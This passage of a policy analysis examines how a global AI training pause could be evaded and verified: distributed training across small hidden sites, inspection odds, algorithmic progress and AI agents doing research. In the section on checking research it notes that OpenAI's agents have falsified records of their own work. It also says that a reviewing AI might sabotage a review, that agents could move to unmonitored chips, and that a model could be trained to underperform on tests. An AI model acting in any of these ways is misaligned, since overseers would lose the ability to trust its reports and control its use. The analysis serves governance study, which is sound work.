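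The model is much less encouraging for MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Two sites could complete a run of that size within two years. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them through random inspections, inspectors would have to visit 78% of the 235,000 candidate sites over that period, or about 91,000 a year.

Using fewer, larger sites would mostly help the inspectors. A single site that could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts of power. Only about fifty American industrial sites use enough to hide that demand, and they are refineries, steel mills and similar plants that regulators already know well.

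### How separate sites can train one model

Ordinary training relies on fast links within one building because chips exchange gradients after every step. In distributed training, each site works on its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then combine their changes, update their copies and repeat the process. If they exchange changes every 50 steps instead of every step, they send a fiftieth as much data, and compression can reduce the amount much further. The best-known version is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training.

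Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models what this costs. Between exchanges the copies drift apart, and combining many different copies gives a worse result than training one. Each site also usually has to hold the whole model in its memory, so the developer may have to train a smaller model for longer than would be ideal. Rahman represents these losses with two factors:

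useful computing = computing performed × η × χ

Here η covers the losses from dividing the work, and χ the loss from training a model of the wrong size. In Rahman's example for 10²⁵ FLOP, η is 0.37 and χ is 0.625, which multiply to 0.23. The sites would perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to produce a model about as good as one a well-planned data centre could train with 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Exchanging data infrequently causes a loss of only 2% to 10%, while the loss from combining many copies is usually much larger.

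The next table lists Rahman's cheapest networks whose sites are each below MIRI's original registration threshold, with ordinary internet connections and up to two years to train. The first column gives FLOP after the losses in η but before those in χ.

| Target | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent well-planned run in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
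| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The first network slightly exceeds its target. The third would cost more than a hundred times as much as the second but provide the equivalent of only about three times as much training.

Parshall used a revised version of Rahman's simulator and estimates that, with connections ten times as fast, the largest network could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with 298 sites within MIRI's limits, rather than 4,706. By the earlier formula, inspectors would need about 75 random visits a year to find one of 4,706 sites, but about 1,200 to find one of 298. Any improvement in distributed training that lets a developer use fewer sites therefore makes the network harder to find as well as cheaper.

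Rahman's figures for large networks are uncertain because the experiments behind the main efficiency factors used at most 16 copies of models with up to 16 billion parameters, and Rahman extends the results to as many as 250 times more copies. The finding that a small network can pass 10²⁴ FLOP depends much less on this extrapolation.

### The largest public runs

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest of these runs that developers have made public. Participants, who needed no permission to join, trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. The run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, according to Rahman, which is almost half of MIRI's limit for new models. The model matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional data centre and released in 2023.

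*Agora* (2026) describes a smaller run that tested how well the method copes with unreliable equipment. The run trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, for 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the run kept going at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster. It used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP in total, according to the standard formula.

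Frontier developers still use far more compute than networks that train models over the internet. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of by mid-2026, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found a similar gap for earlier internet-trained models. Networks of the present size would pose little threat to a pause that banned only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but they would already be a serious concern for one that banned runs above 10²⁴.

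These projects could also recruit strangers and ask openly for help when something broke, which a secret project could not do. Their success shows that the training works, but it is weak evidence that anyone could run it secretly.

Large developers may also link data centres to get around limits on local power supplies. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives an example with 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre and using 10 gigawatts in total. The sites would average more than 400 megawatts each, so satellites could find them individually.

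### How MIRI would catch a network

MIRI's treaty counted chips as a single cluster if they worked together over a network, so it prohibited distributed training above its limits from the start. But the owner of one small site could deny that it was part of a larger cluster. In April 2026 MIRI added a second test for registration, which would cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory used in AI chips, even if its computing speed was below that of 16 H100s.

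The memory test limits each unregistered site to a smaller model. Rahman calculates that the maximum falls from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, so an evader needs about five times as many sites to train an equally good model. MIRI said in its April summary that the test nearly doubled the cost of evasion, but in the full paper, published in May, Rahman estimates the increase at about 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither increase would stop a rich company or a government, but more sites mean more purchases, technician visits and places for an inspector to find.

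MIRI expects three other measures to expose such a network. The first, tracking existing chips from the start of the treaty, would help most against large networks. The 34 sites in Rahman's example would hold at most 544 H100-equivalents, far fewer than would probably still be missing from any inventory.

Whistleblowers are the second measure. MIRI argues that a network would have tens of thousands of sites and that somebody who worked on them would talk. That may be true of a network that large, but Rahman's 10²⁵ FLOP run needs only 34 sites. Parshall estimates that a sixteen-chip site needs about one hands-on repair a year, so one or two technicians could look after 130 sites. Electricians and other building staff might also notice the equipment, but there would still be far fewer potential whistleblowers than MIRI's argument assumes.

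Challenge inspections are the third, and with at most twenty a year in each country they would depend almost entirely on good tips. If American sites were the target and inspectors chose 40 of the 235,000 candidates at random over two years, their chance of finding one of 298 hidden sites would be:

1 − (1 − 40/235,000)²⁹⁸ ≈ 5%

A government searching its own territory could make thousands of visits, but foreign inspectors couldn't, so they would have to learn where to look from chip records, financial investigations or an informant. Finding one site might not stop the training, because newer methods allow it to continue when a site drops out. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

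Rahman also rates the measures separately against private groups and states. A chip registry with location checks and whistleblower programmes both score high against private groups, but against states the registry scores medium and whistleblower programmes score low. The memory test and challenge inspections score medium against both. Monitoring internet traffic scores very low against both, because the traffic is encrypted and there isn't much of it. These ratings are one researcher's judgements rather than measured detection rates, but the lower scores against states are plausible, since a government can punish informants and keep its purchases out of commercial records.

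### How much could stay hidden

The answer depends mostly on whether the government is searching for the breach or committing it.

Suppose a private group in the United States uses sixteen-chip sites hidden behind larger businesses, and the government makes 30,000 random visits a year and always recognises a site it visits. By Parshall's figures, the group would almost certainly be caught before it finished a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and would have about a 2% chance of finishing a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. But with two sites and a target of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have a 55% chance of staying hidden for the full two years. With only 3,000 visits a year, the chance of finishing the 10²⁵ FLOP run would rise to about 71%.

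If the government itself is cheating, other countries can't rely on its electricity records or its police. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. With 10,000 H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about a fifth of the size of Grok 4's, would take a little under five months. This assumes the chips run at 40% of their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, as does Parshall's figure of 20,000 H100s for 10²⁷ FLOP. In 16-bit arithmetic, the run would take about twice as long.

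Nobody has a good estimate of the chance that foreign intelligence agencies would find such a site. The table uses two invented figures, a 30% and a 60% chance of detection per year, to calculate the chance that the five-month run would finish in secret. It assumes the new site takes two years to build, about as long as Epoch AI allows from starting a building's shell at Horinger to full operation.

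| Chance of detection per year | Site already running when the pause begins | Site built during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87% | 42% |
| 60% | 69% | 11% |

A new site is much riskier for the cheat because construction adds two years in which somebody might notice it. The table probably understates the difference, since a building site is easier to spot by satellite than a finished building. An existing site is the bigger problem, because a training run there could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half. Even with a 60% chance of detection per year, the other countries would have less than a 1% chance of finding the site in that time.

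In the same five months, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4. But the site would need about 140 megawatts of power and matching cooling, so it should be much more likely to be detected than the smaller one.

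## Research that needs no large training run

Even if nobody hides a single chip, a pause can erode as researchers find ways to get more ability out of the computing it allows. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run of C FLOP does what once took:

C × gᵗ FLOP

If, for illustration, algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then after two years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. The parties could offset this by cutting the limit ninefold, from 10²⁴ to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. But 36 H100s could complete a run of that size in 90 days, whereas a run at the original limit would need 325, so inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters.

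### How fast a limit erodes

Scher and Thiergart used the threefold figure in 2024. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a similar figure from the falling price of running models that achieve a given test score, after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. That figure is for using models rather than training them, and estimates for training range much more widely. The table applies four rates to MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and its last column shows when a run at the limit would match Grok 4, which was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

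| Source of the rate | Gain per year | What 10²⁴ FLOP does after two years | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | 1.6× | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 13 years |
| Illustrative rate | 3× | 9 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 years |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10× | 10²⁶ | 2.7 years |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 60× | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 years |

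These rates measure different things. Gundlach held the training data and model size fixed, which leaves out any gain from better data. Epoch AI's figure is a best guess that includes gains from data and later stages of training, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. It dates from February 2026, before most of the acceleration in loss that METR found at OpenAI, so it may already be too low.

MIRI looked at how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. Matching an existing level is easier than reaching a new one, partly because developers can use distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's ability using 3% of the training compute. Under MIRI's treaty, the best existing models would stay in use and the limit would be far below the compute used to train them. Developers would therefore spend the first years catching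 up, so the faster rates may be the better guide at first. Those rates would stop applying once a model under the limit matched the best existing one, so the 3.6 × 10²⁷ in the last row is too high.

All of the estimates are shaky because companies seldom publish how much computing they used. Analysts have to draw trend lines through a few models, which can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well on tests with about a fifth of the computing. Extending that trend for a year would imply that efficiency rises by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

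### Whether the gains depend on large runs

Some of the measured efficiency gains may come from larger training runs rather than new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. As Epoch AI reports, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If an industry adopted the Transformer and then enlarged its training runs every year, its efficiency would keep rising even if it discovered nothing else. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that researchers could mistake this for a steady flow of new algorithms.

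If algorithmic progress depends mostly on larger training runs, a limit on training would also erode more slowly, because runs could no longer grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that at a fixed 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have become only about 20 times more efficient in a decade, or 35% a year. But its experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress comes from better data, which would explain why models improved in the year to February 2026 even though training runs hardly grew.

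Researchers also disagree about how much computing it takes to discover a better method. A MIRI study cited by Scher found that developers had produced about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than the capacity of eight H100s. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing, and got opposite answers under two assumptions. It can if small experiments are informative enough, but not if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

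A pause would ease this bottleneck. While training runs keep growing, researchers need methods that work at ever larger scales. Under a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a method would only have to work up to that size, and researchers could test it at a hundredth of that size without needing approval.

### AI agents that do the research

A halt to training lets developers keep using their existing models, which now do a large share of AI research. Running an agent that reads papers, writes code and plans experiments is inference. Developers could fill a data centre with such agents and have them spend the whole pause looking for ways to train models with less compute. Inspectors would find no violation of the halt, even if they could distinguish training from inference perfectly.

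*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures on automation. Claude wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for every human working day by mid-August. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

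These figures show how much the agents do, which is easier to measure than how much they contribute. People at OpenAI still do nearly all the high-level planning, and they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of research judgement in which the company took moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what to do next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When the researcher's choice had been good, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

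Estimates of the overall effect vary. In a March survey, the median Anthropic researcher reported producing about four times as much with Claude. METR (2026) cites another self-reported estimate of about two times and warns that both should be treated with great caution. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By November the company was telling investors that its research might soon be twice as fast.

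Part of the disagreement is about how much the whole field speeds up when researchers become more productive. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. This matters for erosion because the gains multiply. Research that cuts computing needs threefold a year would cut them ninefold a year if it went twice as fast.

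Full automation could speed up progress further through recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues say this depends on r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, because the difficulty of finding new ideas then grows faster than the AI workforce. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, which would make progress ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation if nothing else slowed it. A halt to training would slow it, because developers could build better agents only with runs below the limit. They could still make the existing agents cheaper and run more of them. But Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up the work and recombining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

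A halt would also free chips for this work. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model on 7 August, the computing it devoted to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing went to other models, and the company's percentages imply that the total fell by about 2%. In a longer pause, much of the idle computing would probably go to agents and small experiments unless the agreement covered those too.

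### Twenty-eight ways to check research

Scher's paper on research restrictions examines how governments could verify a ban on AI research but leaves open which research they should ban. Verification would be easier because only tens of thousands of people, by Scher's rough estimate, have skills relevant to frontier AI, and they need large experiments to confirm their most important ideas. A criminal ban would also scare off investors and most researchers. Scher guesses informally that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If methods improved in proportion to effort, a fall to 10% would mean they took twenty years to weaken the pause as much as they otherwise would in two. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, because the best ideas come first and AI agents could replace some of the missing people.

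Cheating is also easier because inspectors cannot reliably find as few as eight chips, and anyone can copy an AI agent. But Scher notes that intrusively monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

The paper lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Five of the mechanisms, including all three in the last group, make violations less likely rather than detect them.

| What they target | Mechanisms, in Scher's order of priority |
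|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations |
| Declared organisations (12) | Code review by AI; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip-design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; teaching researchers the rules; records on request; tests for unexplained gains in ability; controlled workplaces |
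| Declared chips (5) | Review of training runs for new methods; monitoring what models are asked and answer; review of training data; monitoring for forbidden experiments; restricting chips to approved models |
| The spread of dangerous tools (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; keeping algorithms and data secret |

For covert projects, Scher rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering highest. For declared organisations, the best options are automatic reviews of code and of models' tasks, because software could check everything and report only suspected violations. These reviews would catch agents doing forbidden research, which a power meter can't detect. But the reviewing AI could be fooled or might sabotage the review, and OpenAI's agents have already falsified records of their own work. Agents could also move to unmonitored chips,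 because inference needs so few.

Scher also thinks highly of reviewing training runs for new methods. A secret project can test ideas on a few hidden chips, but it may want a large cluster to exploit them fully, and most large clusters would be registered. Inspectors there would compare each run's code with methods known before the ban. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research, even if the inspectors never learned where. A project with its own large hidden data centre could avoid this check, and Scher considers such sites the hardest problem.

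### Whistleblowers and interviews

A secret project needs people, and any of them might report it. If n people know about a breach and each independently has a chance q of reporting it in a given year, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each staff member independently had a 1% chance of exposing a project each year (an invented figure), a project with 200 staff would have an 87% chance of exposure each year, and one with 20 staff would have an 18% chance. AI agents that replace researchers therefore make a project harder to expose, as well as cheaper.

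The formula overstates the chance that someone will speak out about a state project, because the same fear or loyalty can silence everybody. Thousands of people kept quiet about the Soviet biological weapons programme for about 17 years. Punishment can be severe in democracies too. Mordechai Vanunu, a former nuclear technician, told a British newspaper about Israel's secret weapons work in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison.

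Rewards and protection for whistleblowers could raise q. Scher's model is the SEC, the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government that broke a pause would probably pay no fine, so the other members would need a reward fund. Scher also suggests anonymous channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Members would probably have to offer immunity as well, since the people who know most about a banned research project would be guilty of taking part in it.

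Rewards can also attract false reports. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the American government used the story to argue for the 2003 invasion. He later admitted he had made it up. The SEC partly guards against false reports by paying only after a successful case. A treaty body could likewise pay only after inspectors had confirmed a report. Baker and colleagues recommend programmes with a narrow scope that keep reports out of public view, which would also reassure companies that staff were not using the programmes to leak trade secrets.

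Interviews can reach people who would never come forward. Inspectors can question several researchers separately and look for contradictions. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government could oversee an interview to prevent misconduct, but its presence might frighten the researcher into silence. In late 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, but the first scientists they asked would speak only with an Iraqi official present. Investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq, so the refusals were poor evidence that the scientists were hiding any.

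Polygraph tests wouldn't settle whether researchers were cheating. The CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all their staff, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. If 10 of 10,000 researchers were cheating, a test that caught 80% of liars but wrongly flagged 10% of honest people would flag 8 cheats and 999 innocent researchers.

### A sudden jump in ability

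If a pause restricted both computing and research, AI models should improve very little. A new model that did much better than expected would need an explanation. Scher includes tests for such gains among the 28 mechanisms.

The result would be hard to interpret, as Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic released it in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that it scored about 8 points higher on the company's capability index, a gain that had previously taken about six months. The article suggests that Mythos may have been a larger class of model and that Anthropic may have tuned its models to its internal tests. Had a pause been in force, a larger model might itself have been evidence of a breach, but tuning to tests would have been harmless.

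Inspectors would also need to know how much improvement to expect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by models that reason at length before they answer. Someone who had fitted a straight line to the earlier data would have found that acceleration suspicious. Permitted improvements in efficiency would make the expected rate even harder to estimate.

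A careful cheat could avoid the test by keeping its best model private, or by training the model to do badly when it recognises a test. A jump is therefore a good reason to ask for training records, but the absence of one is very weak evidence that no secret work is under way.

### When researchers stop publishing

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who was serving in the air force, visited a university library to see how foreign scientists had responded to his work on nuclear fission. He found no response, and he saw that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flyorov concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret and wrote to Stalin in April. He was right. American physicists had begun to withhold papers voluntarily in 1940, and the bomb project had since grown out of the same research.

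Flyorov had unusually good evidence. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, so the subject was neither obscure nor exhausted, and several well-known physicists stopped publishing at about the same time. But their silence showed only that the work was secret, not how far it had got. Soviet spies had already obtained more detailed reports from Britain.

The same signal would be much weaker in AI. The leading companies already keep their best methods to themselves for commercial reasons, so a secret project could start without any visible change. Researchers also stop publishing when they change jobs, become managers or lose interest. If silence were twice as likely with a secret project as without one, it would raise the estimated probability of a secret project from 10% to only 18%. A research ban could make silence even less informative, because reviews before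 publication would delay or stop legitimate papers too.

A halt in publishing would be stronger evidence of secret research if it affected one specialised group whose members had all kept their jobs, and if their employer was also buying chips without explanation. Looking only for silence would miss researchers who break a ban openly. Scher expects that some people who oppose a ban on principle might publish forbidden research, and reading the scientific literature would be enough to find them.

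### Scientific freedom

Many of these measures would be alarming in any other field. Inspectors could read researchers' messages, approve their plans, delay their papers and search their homes. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could do a lot of damage by writing the rules badly. Chan and colleagues add that a government might slow research at every company except a favoured one. *Article IX* from If Anyone Builds It sets out the research rules in MIRI's treaty and suggests exploring whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence at humanity's expense should count as a crime against humanity. A young researcher unsure what was legal might well choose another subject.

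Defenders reply that society already restricts dangerous research. Ethics boards review experiments on people, regulators approve drug trials before they start, and American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody creates it. In 1979 the American government used that law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. But it dropped the case six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere. The case supports the defenders' claim that the law already restricts such information, but also their opponents' doubt that such a ban works.

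The comparison with drug trials is also imperfect. A drug trial puts identifiable patients at risk, and a regulator can judge that risk from the plan. Scher concedes that it is inherently difficult to predict what a piece of AI research will lead to. A cheaper way to train a medical model may also be a cheaper way to train a dangerous one, so the rules would either restrict a lot of harmless work or miss a lot of dangerous work. Automatic review could speed up the process and protect researchers' privacy, but somebody would still have to decide what to forbid.

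Leaving research alone wouldn't spare people from inspection, though. If methods improved tenfold a year, governments that wanted to hold AI capability constant would have to cut a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²² within two years. Three or four H100s could complete a run of that size in 90 days, so inspectors looking for clusters that small would have to search universities, small companies and some homes. Restricting the research of tens of thousands of specialists would intrude on fewer people, but only while the research still needs specialists. If AI agents can do it on a handful of chips, governments would have to watch the chips as well.
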